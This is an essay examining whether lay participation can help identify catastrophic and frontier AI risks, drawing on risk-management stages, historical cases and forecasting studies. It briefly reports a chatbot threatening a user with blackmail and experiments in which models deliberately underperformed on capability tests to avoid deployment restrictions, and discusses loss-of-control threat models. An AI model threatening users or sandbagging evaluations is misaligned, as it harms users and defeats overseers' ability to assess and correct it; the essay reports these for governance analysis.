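# Whether participatory harm identification can address catastrophic and frontier AI risks

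## What is participatory harm identification, and why is its use for frontier AI risk disputed?

Participatory harm identification means finding actual or possible harms of artificial intelligence (AI) by asking people outside the community of experts and developers. Much of what these people contribute is lived experience, which is knowledge gained from having gone through something. For instance, one user of an early version of a leading chatbot reported that it had threatened them, writing "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites the message as a case of an AI system producing output that nobody intended.

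The usual argument for asking lay people to identify harms is that experts overlook things. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating the harms of biased AI, notes that harm identification often relies on experts and suggests that lay people may reveal everyday consequences that expert assessments miss. A lay participant is someone without professional expertise in the risk under discussion, so a software engineer counts as lay in a discussion of pathogens.

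Answering questions about harm gives a person no power over what happens next. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) applies a scale of participation to foundation models, the large models that others adapt to many uses. The scale runs from consultation, where developers collect people's views, to ownership, where participants shape the whole design process. Harm identification usually sits near the consultation end. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) drew on interviews with twelve people, nine of them at commercial AI labs, between September 2022 and January 2023. It found that participatory practice was piecemeal and gave participants no decision-making power. Whether that is a defect depends on the purpose, since a person can report a harm without a vote on the remedy.

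### Who takes part

Writers on participation disagree about who "the public" is. Groves and colleagues point out that the word may cover citizens, lay people, end users or everyone a system affects. In practice, four groups take part, and they have different kinds of knowledge.

Users know how a system behaves in ordinary use, on tasks that no tester thought of. Affected communities include people who have never used the product. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of a person depicted in a deepfake. *Queering the Audits* (2026) describes community auditing in which queer people assess AI harms from lived experience. It sorts the harms into four categories that people without technical training can apply consistently: content (what systems produce or flag), conduct (what behaviour they enable), contact (which connections they make or cut), and contract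 (the terms on which people use them).

Volunteer testers do red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or do harm in order to find its weaknesses. They need persistence and ingenuity more than personal experience of the harm. Not all red-teamers are lay people; Suresh and colleagues record that the network OpenAI announced in September 2023 recruited outside domain experts.

Citizens chosen by lot need no special experience or skill. A mini-public is a group chosen by lot to resemble the population, which learns about an issue, deliberates and reports. Unlike an ordinary opinion poll, a deliberative poll gives a representative sample balanced information and has its members discuss the issue. It surveys them before and after to show any change of opinion.

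### Frontier AI and its catastrophic risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems (those that can perform a wide variety of tasks) at a given time, so the systems it refers to change. European Union (EU) law uses a numerical threshold. According to the European Commission, the AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or elementary calculations. The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice for the companies concerned, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, hosts its safety text online as the *Safety & Security Chapter*. The experts who led the drafting assumed that this chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that the law's threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

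Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death or permanent loss of human control. The threshold is a matter of choice. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. The paper gave more than 1 million deaths or more than USD 100 billion in financial loss as examples of a catastrophic outcome. For 18 of the risks, the experts put the chance of such an outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10% if the world carried on as usual. The financial threshold is much lower than the death threshold, since a single severe hurricane can cost USD 100 billion, and this may explain some of the high estimates.

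These risks fall into three families. The first is misuse, in which a person causes harm with the help of an AI system. It includes large cyberattacks and weapons uplift, which is the added ability to make or use a weapon that a person gains from an AI system. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a recent international expert consensus that frontier models are lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse.

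Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intent and people cannot correct or stop them. Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for it: the system has capabilities that could undermine control, it has a tendency to use them that way, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so.

Structural risk arises from how AI changes institutions, incentives and the distribution of power, rather than from a single failure or attacker. There may be no single event that marks its start. Some authors call much the same thing "systemic risk". This can cause confusion because EU law uses that phrase for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models in general, including weapons and loss of control.

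Few of the people who study these catastrophes also study participation. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe that AI safety researchers tend to describe their field in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems and to treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal to it. They want researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic harms to work together much more closely. According to Suresh and colleagues, participatory work on AI has consisted of small case studies of particular applications. Some of the disagreement about participation may come from this separation between the fields rather than from the risks themselves.

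### What participation could mean at each stage

Risk management is what an organisation does to bring risk down to an acceptable level. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes the stages of risk management from international standards. Risk identification means finding and describing hazards, possible events and consequences. Risk analysis means estimating how likely and how severe each harm is. Risk evaluation means comparing that estimate with a standard to decide whether the risk is acceptable. (A "model evaluation" is a test of what a model can do, and is part of risk analysis.) Monitoring runs alongside these stages and continues after release.

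At the identification stage, a lay person might report a harm, as the chatbot's user did, or imagine one. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) lists a card game, scenario planning and audits by end users among the existing methods. It also notes that published catalogues of AI risk largely organise risks that people already know. Companies mostly turn to experts for new ones. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provides for workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes. Under the EU Code, lay input can inform the list of risks that a company compiles, but every signatory must assess weapons risks, loss of control and cyber offence, whatever anyone reports. Because those risks are already on the list, lay people could only add routes to disaster that the company had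 not considered.

At the analysis stage, lay people could instead supply facts that severity depends on, such as how a town would cope if its hospital's computers failed, or they could serve as testers. Asking them to estimate probabilities is more doubtful. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code lists "lay interviews, surveys, community consultations, or other participatory research methods" among the ways to gather information at this stage and gives effects on vulnerable groups as an example of what to study. Companies may choose other methods.

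At the evaluation stage, participation would mean giving laypeople a say in how much risk is too much. The Code specifies no role for laypeople in this decision. Companies set their own criteria, mostly as tiers of model capability, whereas older industries such as aviation have numerical limits on the probability of disaster. A company must describe whether input from outside actors influences its decision to proceed, but it could apparently comply by saying that none does.

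Participation is easiest to picture in monitoring. The Code suggests end-user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and frequent dialogue with affected people. For catastrophic risk, the hope is that someone will notice a precursor, a smaller event that has the same cause as a feared catastrophe and can be observed before it. Incident databases serve this purpose imperfectly because many depend on voluntary reports.

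### Four objections

Doubts about using these methods for catastrophic risk combine four objections, and an answer to one of them may leave the others untouched.

Lived experience counts as evidence because the person was there, but nobody has lived through a loss of control over AI or an AI-assisted pandemic. If the loss is permanent, the first testimony will come too late to use. Suresh and colleagues come close to this objection when they argue that the governance of foundation models involves asking people to speculate about "risks that may be quite far from participants' lived realities". In their example, a high-school teacher can weigh the concrete trade-offs of an AI tutor in the classroom, but would find it much harder to say whether "being respectful" matters more than "conveying clear intentions" for a model that serves everyone. They propose concentrating participation in particular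 domains, such as health care, finance and journalism. *Participatory AI* (2025) makes a similar choice because of cost and scale, since no community process could realistically take part in training a foundation model. Neither work is mainly about catastrophe, but both remedies could miss a danger that arises in the general model before anyone adapts it to a domain.

Participatory harm identification also faces a technical difficulty, because a dangerous model may look harmless in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of ability after being told that higher scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment. A researcher can detect this by running the same test with and without the warning, but a user cannot detect it from one polite answer. Similarly, someone untrained in biology cannot tell a working laboratory protocol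 from a plausible but wrong one, so they cannot judge whether a model gave real help with making a weapon.

Even if lay participants could follow the science, sharing it with them might be a mistake. An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information, for instance by helping someone do harm. To judge whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, participants have to see that help, and each additional participant is another person who might leak or use it. The EU Code lets companies remove material from their public summaries where publication would weaken safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information, which leaves outsiders to work from an incomplete text. The organisers of an open process therefore have to choose between informing participants, which spreads the hazard, and asking them to judge without the information.

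Finally, it is unclear whom to ask. Participatory methods usually begin with the people a system affects most. For self-driving cars, one engineering standard that Ziosi and colleagues cite lists drivers, pedestrians, taxicab unions and disability advocates, among others. No such list is possible for a global catastrophe. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and those groups include nearly everyone. According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. For human extinction, that means the whole world, so the principle cannot be used to identify people with special knowledge to contribute.

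### The opposing view

Defenders of participation can accept much of this and still deny that it is a reason to leave the work to experts. Experts have not lived through an AI catastrophe either. They also disagree about loss of control. Bengio and colleagues report that some find human extinction plausible while others consider such outcomes implausible. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which examines how developers argue that a frontier system is safe, describes it as currently unclear which hazardous events developers should identify. Expert attention is also uneven. Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on models' capabilities and tendencies, with less systematic attention to the settings in which people deploy them. Users and workers know those settings well.

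A sceptic will reply that expertise does not require having lived through the event. A virologist who has never seen an engineered pandemic still knows how viruses spread. This reply seems stronger for biological weapons, where the underlying science is old, than for loss of control, where it is new. How much weaker the reply is for loss of control is disputed.

Defenders also argue that deciding what risk to accept is not a technical question. Two people can agree that a model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster and disagree about whether to release it, without either being wrong about the facts. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats even the estimates as partly subjective, because infrastructure damage that a rich country could afford may be catastrophic elsewhere. It concludes that industry alone should not set the limits, and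 cites a survey in which between 51% and 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set them. Bengio and colleagues add that no established mechanism currently exists for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

A regulator or a panel of specialists would satisfy the experts in that survey just as well as a third party drawn from the public. Involving ordinary citizens, rather than just someone besides the companies, therefore needs a separate argument, which is more about democracy than about anyone's ability to foresee a catastrophe.

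## Can lived experience reveal a harm that has never happened?

The doubt about lived experience amounts to a short argument:

1. Experience gives evidence only of things that have happened.
2. No AI catastrophe has happened.
3. Therefore, experience gives no evidence about an AI catastrophe.

If the two premises are true, the conclusion applies to experts as much as to anyone else. Someone who uses the argument to justify leaving the work to specialists must therefore show that specialists have another source of knowledge that lay people lack.

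### What a few quiet years are worth

The second premise is true by the usual thresholds for a catastrophe, such as a million deaths. But people have also experienced the absence of a catastrophe, which they naturally find reassuring. How much it should reassure them can partly be calculated.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the public has used powerful chatbots for about four years without a catastrophe. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year and the years are independent. If that chance were 53%, four quiet years in a row would happen about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). By the usual convention, a record rules out a probability at 95% confidence if that probability would produce the record less than 5% of the time. Four quiet years therefore rule out only yearly chances above about 53%. It would take 29 quiet years to rule out a yearly chance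 of 10%, and about 300 to rule out 1%.

50% is still not a sensible estimate, but a sensible one has to come from something other than the record. Suppose an optimist puts the yearly chance at 1% and a pessimist puts it at 10%. Four years without a catastrophe were 96% likely if the optimist is right and 66% likely if the pessimist is, so they favour the optimist by a factor of only about 1.5. Someone who started out undecided between the two should now think the optimist is about 59% likely to be right. Even this overstates the value of the record, because the calculation treats the models of 2022 and 2026 as equally dangerous.

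Extinction poses a further problem. Scientists estimate the risks of natural dangers such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and supernovae from how often they have occurred. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this method systematically underestimates the risk of any catastrophe that leaves no observers, because survivors cannot have observed their own extinction.

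Survivors' records can understate the risk of a catastrophe that usually leaves no survivors. Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone nine times out of ten. About 100 planets suffer the catastrophe, and about 10 of those still have inhabitants afterwards. Of the 910 planets still inhabited, only 10, or 1.1%, have a catastrophe in their history. If the inhabitants estimated the risk from their pooled records, they would put it at about a ninth of its true value. If the catastrophe always killed everyone, every surviving planet would have a clean record, whatever the risk had been.

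Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the fact that only survivors can examine the record of past disasters. This bias is negligible for most of the disasters that people call catastrophic. A pandemic that killed a million people would leave billions of witnesses, and a permanent loss of control over AI might leave many too. For those disasters, the only problem is that the record is short. In either case, experts have the same record as everyone else, so if they know more about the risk, they must have learned it from something other than that record.

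### Knowing the parts

The first premise is false as it stands. People learn from experience how things behave and use that knowledge to work out what would happen in situations that have never arisen. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A cold night had caused the elastic seals in its booster rockets to fail. Six months earlier, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the seals, had warned his managers of a catastrophe with loss of life. The day before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that the weather was too cold to launch. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled the engineers.

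The shuttle's record could not have settled that dispute. Its 24 flights without losing a crew ruled out only failure rates above about 12% per flight. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. Both figures were consistent with 24 safe flights. Boisjoly was worried because he knew what cold could do to the seals.

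Price argues that people should not dismiss warnings about AI for lack of statistics, and that the worse an outcome would be, the less probable it needs to be to deserve attention. He concedes that the two cases differ. Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the part they warned about, whereas AI scientists in 2023 were warning about systems that nobody had built.

So far, this reply supports consulting experts more than lay people, because engineers understood the seals and passengers would not have. Lay experience can help only if the path to an AI catastrophe involves something that lay people know as well as Boisjoly knew his seals.

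### Experience and expertise

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists of science Collins and Evans (2002) offer a way to decide whose knowledge is relevant. They thought their colleagues had made a good case for involving more people in technical decisions but had not explained where to stop. They distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to contribute to the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an informed conversation with the people who do that work. *American Scientist* gives Collins himself as the model of an interactional expert. After long research among physicists who search for gravitational waves, he can discuss their subject convincingly but cannot perform their experiments.

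Neither kind of expertise requires a certificate. Uncertified expertise requires experience, but experience alone is not enough. Collins and Evans remark that a person may have huge experience of lying in bed in the morning without being an expert at it, since anyone could do it as well without practice.

Even watching an event firsthand can mislead. In July 1984, Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a high-speed train into a flask for carrying spent nuclear fuel, in front of spectators and television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman invited the public to conclude that the method of transport was safe. Specialists noticed that the test had no rails beyond the point of impact, which might have pierced the flask, and no wheels on the wagon under it, which could have dug into the ground and made the impact worse. Collins and Evans conclude that the public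 should have had a smaller role in judging the test because it lacked the knowledge to interpret what it saw.

The lack of first-hand testimony about AI catastrophes is a weaker objection to participatory harm identification than it appears. A survivor of an AI-assisted epidemic could describe the illness and the state of the hospitals, but might have no idea what part AI had played. Understanding the catastrophe would still require people who could explain its cause.

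### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

The best-known case of local knowledge about a new hazard comes from Cumbria, in north-west England. In early May 1986, thunderstorms brought down radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on upland farms there. The government first said there would be no effect, but on 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks. The restrictions covered about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep across the country, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026). The last of them ended in June 2012, after 26 years.

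The three-week forecast rested on a causal model that was partly right. Officials had found lamb with 1,500 becquerels of radioactivity per kilogram, against a limit of 1,000. Lambs excrete half of their caesium about every 12 days, so on clean grass that figure would have fallen to roughly 450 in three weeks. But scientists had studied caesium in lowland clay, which binds it so that plants cannot take it up. In the acidic, peaty upland soil, caesium kept passing into the grass and back into the lambs.

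*Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Wynne's 1992 study based on in-depth interviews with the farmers, found that they had been right about several things the scientists had overlooked. To test whether a mineral called bentonite would reduce contamination, researchers spread it on hillside plots and fenced sheep in on them. The farmers pointed out that these sheep were used to roaming open land and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The researchers ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for that reason. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner grass of the valleys. The farmers knew there was too little of it, and one said that the grazing would be "reduced to a desert in days".

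The farmers corrected the scientists about sheep and grazing, but retellings of the case often credit them with more. Waldman, in *The Physicist and the Shepherd*, writes that the scientists predicted three weeks while the farmers predicted years. Wynne gives a different account of how the error about the soil came to light. Contamination stayed high over the next two years, and scientists went looking for the reason. One farmer's own theory was "we don't know". Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known all along and had warned the government at the time, but that its advisers had ignored them. So the scientists learned of their error about the chemistry from measurements, and possibly from these ecologists, rather than from the farmers.

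This is still a good counterexample to the first premise. Fallout from Chernobyl was new to the farmers, but they knew how sheep behave, and the consequences of the fallout depended partly on that behavior. The scientists went wrong by applying a sound model outside the conditions in which they had tested it. Judging something new is still difficult with a causal model in place of experience, because somebody has to decide whether the new case resembles the old one.

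The farmers' suspicion of the nearby Sellafield nuclear site is harder to assess. A reactor there had caught fire in 1957, when the site was called Windscale, and the authorities had kept much about the fire secret. When Wynne asked farmers why they doubted that the caesium came from Chernobyl, many talked about the fire. Scientists insisted that the ratio between two forms of caesium showed that it came from Chernobyl. Officials later admitted that only about half of it did, and that the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

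The farmers were partly right, then, without knowing any nuclear physics. Collins and Evans call this ability to judge a claim by the record and interests of whoever makes it "discrimination". But people who distrusted the site would probably have suspected it whether or not it was to blame, so one partial success is little evidence of how reliable such suspicions are. Some farmers supported their suspicions by noting that steam from the site's cooling towers drifted onto the hills where contamination was worst.

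Collins and Evans argue that the Cumbrian case involved two groups of experts, one of which had no formal qualifications, and so shows nothing about lay people. They ask the reader to imagine that London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would then have owned the sheep and had a right to a say in their fate, but the farmers would still have had all the expertise.

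The farmers were lay participants by the definition this topic usually needs, since they had no professional expertise in radioactive fallout. But Collins and Evans are right that a random sample of the British public would not have known about the valley grass. The case supports finding the people whose work a hazard affects, but not consulting everyone. It also suggests that such people may need help to be heard. Collins and Evans compare the farmers with AIDS activists in San Francisco, who gained a part in scientific discussions of treatment only after learning the language of the science.

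### Standpoint theory

The farmers learned what they knew from their work. According to standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers developed from Marxism, a person's position in a hierarchy also affects what they can notice. The theory's central claim is that people whom a society marginalises may know some things better than the people it favours. Wylie (2003) calls this the inversion thesis in *Why Standpoint Matters*.

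Wylie's main illustration is a detective novel, Barbara Neely's *Blanche on the Lam*, about a black domestic worker in the house of a rich white family. The family talk in front of her as though she were not there. She also disposes of their rubbish and hears their history from people who know other domestic workers, so she is better placed than the police to solve a murder. Low-ranking workers in an organisation that uses AI might similarly see failures that nobody reports to its directors.

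The theory is more limited than this example may suggest. Wylie denies that oppressed people automatically know more, and says any advantage depends on the question. Following the philosopher Uma Narayan, she notes that people may understand the daily workings of their oppression without knowing its causes. Workers in a border factory know in detail how managers squeeze more work out of them, but they may not know why international investors moved the factory there or where it will go next. This limit matters a great deal for AI, because many of the causes of a catastrophe would lie inside a model or a company that outsiders cannot inspect.

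In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, Sandra Harding (1993) argues that research should start from marginalised lives because they prompt questions that do not occur to people in dominant groups. She puts more weight on these questions than on knowledge, and the answers may lie elsewhere, for instance in the conduct of policymakers. One of her examples is housework and the care of children and the sick. Men who were free for abstract thought because women did this work tended to regard it as natural, and did not ask why it fell to women.

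This version of the theory suits an unprecedented risk better, since a question can be useful even if the person asking it cannot answer it. A call centre employee might ask who would notice if the AI system that now checks the staff's work went wrong. An engineer with access to the system might then discover that nobody would.

Philosophers disagree about whether a standpoint comes with a social position or takes effort to acquire. *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory* defends the traditional view that people achieve one by struggling against a dominant ideology. It replies to the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, who argues that requiring this struggle can lead people to dogmatically exclude some perspectives. If the traditional view is right, a single survey of affected people will miss much of what they could contribute, because they need time to work out together what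 their experiences have in common.

Wylie thinks that social position alone can sometimes affect which questions people raise. Her evidence comes from archaeology, where most of those who raised neglected questions about gender in past societies were women. Nearly half of those who attended the first conference on the subject, in 1989, disavowed any affiliation with feminism.

### The familiar parts of an AI catastrophe

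Lay people have little experience that bears on an AI model's capabilities or tendencies, but loss of control also depends on how people deploy the model, and lay people have plenty of experience relevant to that. Many have worked somewhere that came to depend on a computer system until nobody remembered how to do the job without it, and many have reported a fault to a manager who did nothing. People who lived near Windscale know how an institution can behave after an accident it would prefer to keep quiet.

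Any of these could contribute to a catastrophe. An AI system is harder to correct if switching it off would stop a hospital from working, and a warning does no good if the people in charge ignore it, as *Challenger*'s engineers found.

People's memories of ignored warnings are a biased sample, because people remember the warnings that came true and forget the ones that came to nothing. Their stories can help identify risks by showing that a kind of failure is possible, but they don't show how common it is. Whether users notice precursors is a separate question, as is how accurately lay people foresee new risks, which surveys can test.

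How much participants can contribute also depends on what the organisers ask. *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)* (Kahn and Kohli, 2024) describes research in rural Togo, where the government had used mobile-phone records and machine learning to decide who should receive cash payments during the Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers first asked villagers to imagine good and bad uses of phone data, and often got blank stares. They then used pictures and stories to explain what the records contained, and asked people how they would feel if a spouse, the village or the government saw theirs. This time the villagers had a lot to say, and they worried about what disclosure would do to their relations with family and neighbours, whereas privacy specialists had worried about surveillance, consent and the re-identification of anonymous data.

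These people used their knowledge of village life to judge a hypothetical disclosure. The harm was small and familiar, so the study does not show that the same method would work for a catastrophe. It does suggest that a nurse will have more to say about a day on which the hospital's AI system gives wrong doses than about how AI might end civilisation. Kahn and Kohli similarly argue that passengers can say whether a plane is comfortable, but structural engineers should decide whether it is strong enough.

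The original argument fails because experience of the parts can be evidence about the whole, but a narrower argument holds. Experience bears on an unprecedented event only through the parts that resemble something a person already knows, and some routes to catastrophe have few such parts near the start. Life on a farm or a hospital ward does not reveal whether a model is hiding an ability from its testers, or whether its instructions for growing a pathogen would work. Lay experience is more useful for the later stages, when the danger reaches workplaces and public services.

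Experts have an advantage on these technical questions, but its size varies with the subject. Collins and Evans think specialists will probably settle some disputes in time, but they expect no agreement in the foreseeable future on disputes in "historical" sciences, which study unique trends. They call the science of global warming "reflexive" as well as historical, because the outcome depends on what people decide to do about it.

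Laboratories can settle most questions about a pathogen's biology. Loss of control looks more like global warming, since it would be a single event and would depend on how companies and governments behave. There is no comparable history of measurements. Experts who forecast it could repeat the mistake that government scientists made about caesium, and assume that a new setting works like one they have studied. People who know the workplaces and institutions involved can check the experts' assumptions about them, but only other specialists can check assumptions about what happens inside the model.

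## How well do lay people foresee and judge unprecedented risks?

Foresight requires at least three abilities, and a person may have one without the others: naming a possible harm, estimating how likely it is, and ranking it against other harms. A nurse might describe exactly how a hospital's AI system could kill patients without knowing whether that would happen once a year or once a century. Lay people are reasonably good at naming harms but bad at estimating how likely they are. Their rankings are harder to assess because there is no agreed correct ranking to compare them with.

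### Naming harms

In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 people in the United States to imagine an AI system like the chatbots of the time, and then a far more capable one five to ten years later. Each participant picked the task they thought AI would change most, such as medical diagnosis, and described in their own words what would happen if someone misused the system or it worked badly.

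Some participants mentioned human extinction without prompting, in 5.8% of the answers about misuse (about 17 people) and 2.0% of those about failure (about six). One wrote "human race eliminated by machines". These shares are small, but the questions concerned a single application, often in medicine or education, where extinction is not an obvious concern. Manipulation (12.9%) and misinformation (12.5%) were more common answers about misuse, and physical harm (23.7%) was more common for failure.

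Weapons and concentration of power do not appear in the published table of harms, although 4.1% of the misuse answers mentioned help for criminals. The table lists only the most frequent categories, so a few people may have named weapons or concentration of power. Anyone could check, because Mun and colleagues released all the responses. They had GPT-4 sort three-quarters of the answers, and it agreed with the human coders fairly well but not perfectly, so the smallest percentages could be off by several people.

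A larger survey found more concern about control. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025, and 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports that this group's main reasons were the erosion of human abilities and connections (27%), damage to accurate information (18%), doubts about people's ability to control AI (17%), and crime and other malicious uses (11%). The "control" category is broad. The man Pew quotes to illustrate it was worried that society would regulate AI too slowly, which is different from fearing that AI systems would resist correction.

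Naming extinction as an AI risk takes little foresight from anyone who has seen *The Terminator*. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) notes that such films have given the public its reference points for loss of control. Developers already list extinction as a risk, so lay answers are more useful when they add harms that experts have missed. Mun and colleagues compared their participants' answers with an expert taxonomy and found that the participants had added distrust of AI, distrust of institutions and stalled progress. One participant feared "decreased trust in the medical professionals", which would make any epidemic harder to contain, including one caused by AI. Participants seldom mentioned environmental harm or the labour behind training data, both of which the experts had covered.

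Both omitted harms arise before a product reaches its users. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* found the same weakness in a more controlled way. The researchers wrote 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot to illustrate 12 ways in which generative AI fails, and eight experts judged which failures each one showed. Each of 960 US participants then received one scenario. Participants were widely aware of failures that are visible in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures in design and release, such as how the developer had collected its data.

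The list of 12 failures came from publicly reported incidents, so the study did not test whether participants could foresee unprecedented risks. The result is still a bad sign for foreseeing catastrophic risks, because participants tended to miss the kind of mistake a company makes when it releases a model after too little testing.

AI researchers do not name catastrophes much more often than lay people do. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 and asked which one thing worried them most. Existential risk (extinction or comparable permanent ruin) came up in 3.4% of the answers, alignment and control in 4.0%, concentration of power in 3.9%, and malicious use in 10.6%. Weapons had no separate category. Asking about someone's greatest worry is different from asking about the harms of a chosen application, so these results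 do not show that the public thinks about extinction more than researchers do. But if not focusing on catastrophe disqualified lay people from identifying harms, it would disqualify most AI researchers too.

### Estimating probabilities

The best evidence on estimates comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The institute also put some of the questions to college graduates, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States. The groups' median answers were as follows.

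| Question | College graduates | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 2% | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |
| Year of human extinction | 2500 | 6261 | 15,000 |
| People born from 2023 onwards | 9 billion | 135 billion | 500 billion |

On AI, the graduates' answers were close to the experts', but this is less impressive because their answers were not stable. When the organisers asked members of the public for the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds instead, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. It isn't clear how much of the difference came from the examples and how much from the format. Perhaps many people meant "very unlikely" both times and chose whatever number seemed to express that. Either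 way, someone who wanted a frightening or reassuring figure from the public could get it by changing how the question was asked.

The graduates' answers about the future also fit together poorly. About 130 million people are born each year, so 9 billion births would take only about 70 years, not the 477 years until 2500. Williams, who summarised these results with the institute, notes that even if women had only 1.2 children each, at least 10 billion more people would be born before 2200. Experts and superforecasters were inconsistent in the same direction, but less so. Their medians for future births were three to four times lower than current birth rates would imply, against about seven times for the graduates, and a falling birth rate could account for some of that. (These are medians for whole groups, so no individual need have given both answers.)

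Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of them, on subjects including AI, weapons and energy. The educated public, a group of graduates, scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which would put a typical member of the group at about the 3rd percentile of participants. Part of this gap may reflect effort, since the graduates filled in a survey while tournament participants had months to think and argue.

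Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated how fast AI would progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change. These results lower the standard that the public's estimates failed to meet, but they do little to make those estimates more credible.

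Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation among tournament participants. Asking many lay people may not correct their estimates in the same way, because averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person. If a percentage scale pushes everybody's answer upwards, the median will be too high however many people are asked.

### What one evening can do

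Lay estimates can also change quickly. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superintelligent AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that 89 attendees gave before and after the event. Soares, a co-author of the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

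Those medians make the change look larger than it was. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from one range (40–60%) to the next (60–80%). The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents did not change their answer. The changes were concentrated among people new to the subject. Nine of the 15 who had heard "a little" about it raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

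Newcomers also became more confident. Kestin and Soares interpret the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. They may be right, but persuasive rhetoric would produce the same pattern, and no comparison group heard from a sceptic instead. A mini-public that hears from several experts over multiple days would be a fairer test of informed lay judgement.

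The starting figure of 50% is also ten times the median of 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, but the two figures measure different things. Kestin and Soares took their question from that survey and added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who sees a 50% chance of disaster if nobody intervenes, but a 90% chance that governments will intervene successfully, would put the overall risk at only 5%.

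Self-selection probably matters at least as much. Before the event, 93% of respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey that used the same wording. The audience was also not especially lay, since 42 of the 89 people said they had already heard a great deal about the subject or knew it at expert level. The study is better evidence of how newcomers respond to one good advocate than of what the public thinks.

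### Dread, availability and scope

Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes surveys that examined why some hazards alarm people more than others. People rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new or controllable they were, and two dimensions captured much of the variation in their ratings. People *dread* a hazard when it seems uncontrollable, fatal, potentially catastrophic and unfair in whom it harms. They see it as *unknown* when it is new, invisible, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science.

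The more lay people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts' judgements of risk followed the expected number of deaths more closely. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, both ranked nuclear power the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th.

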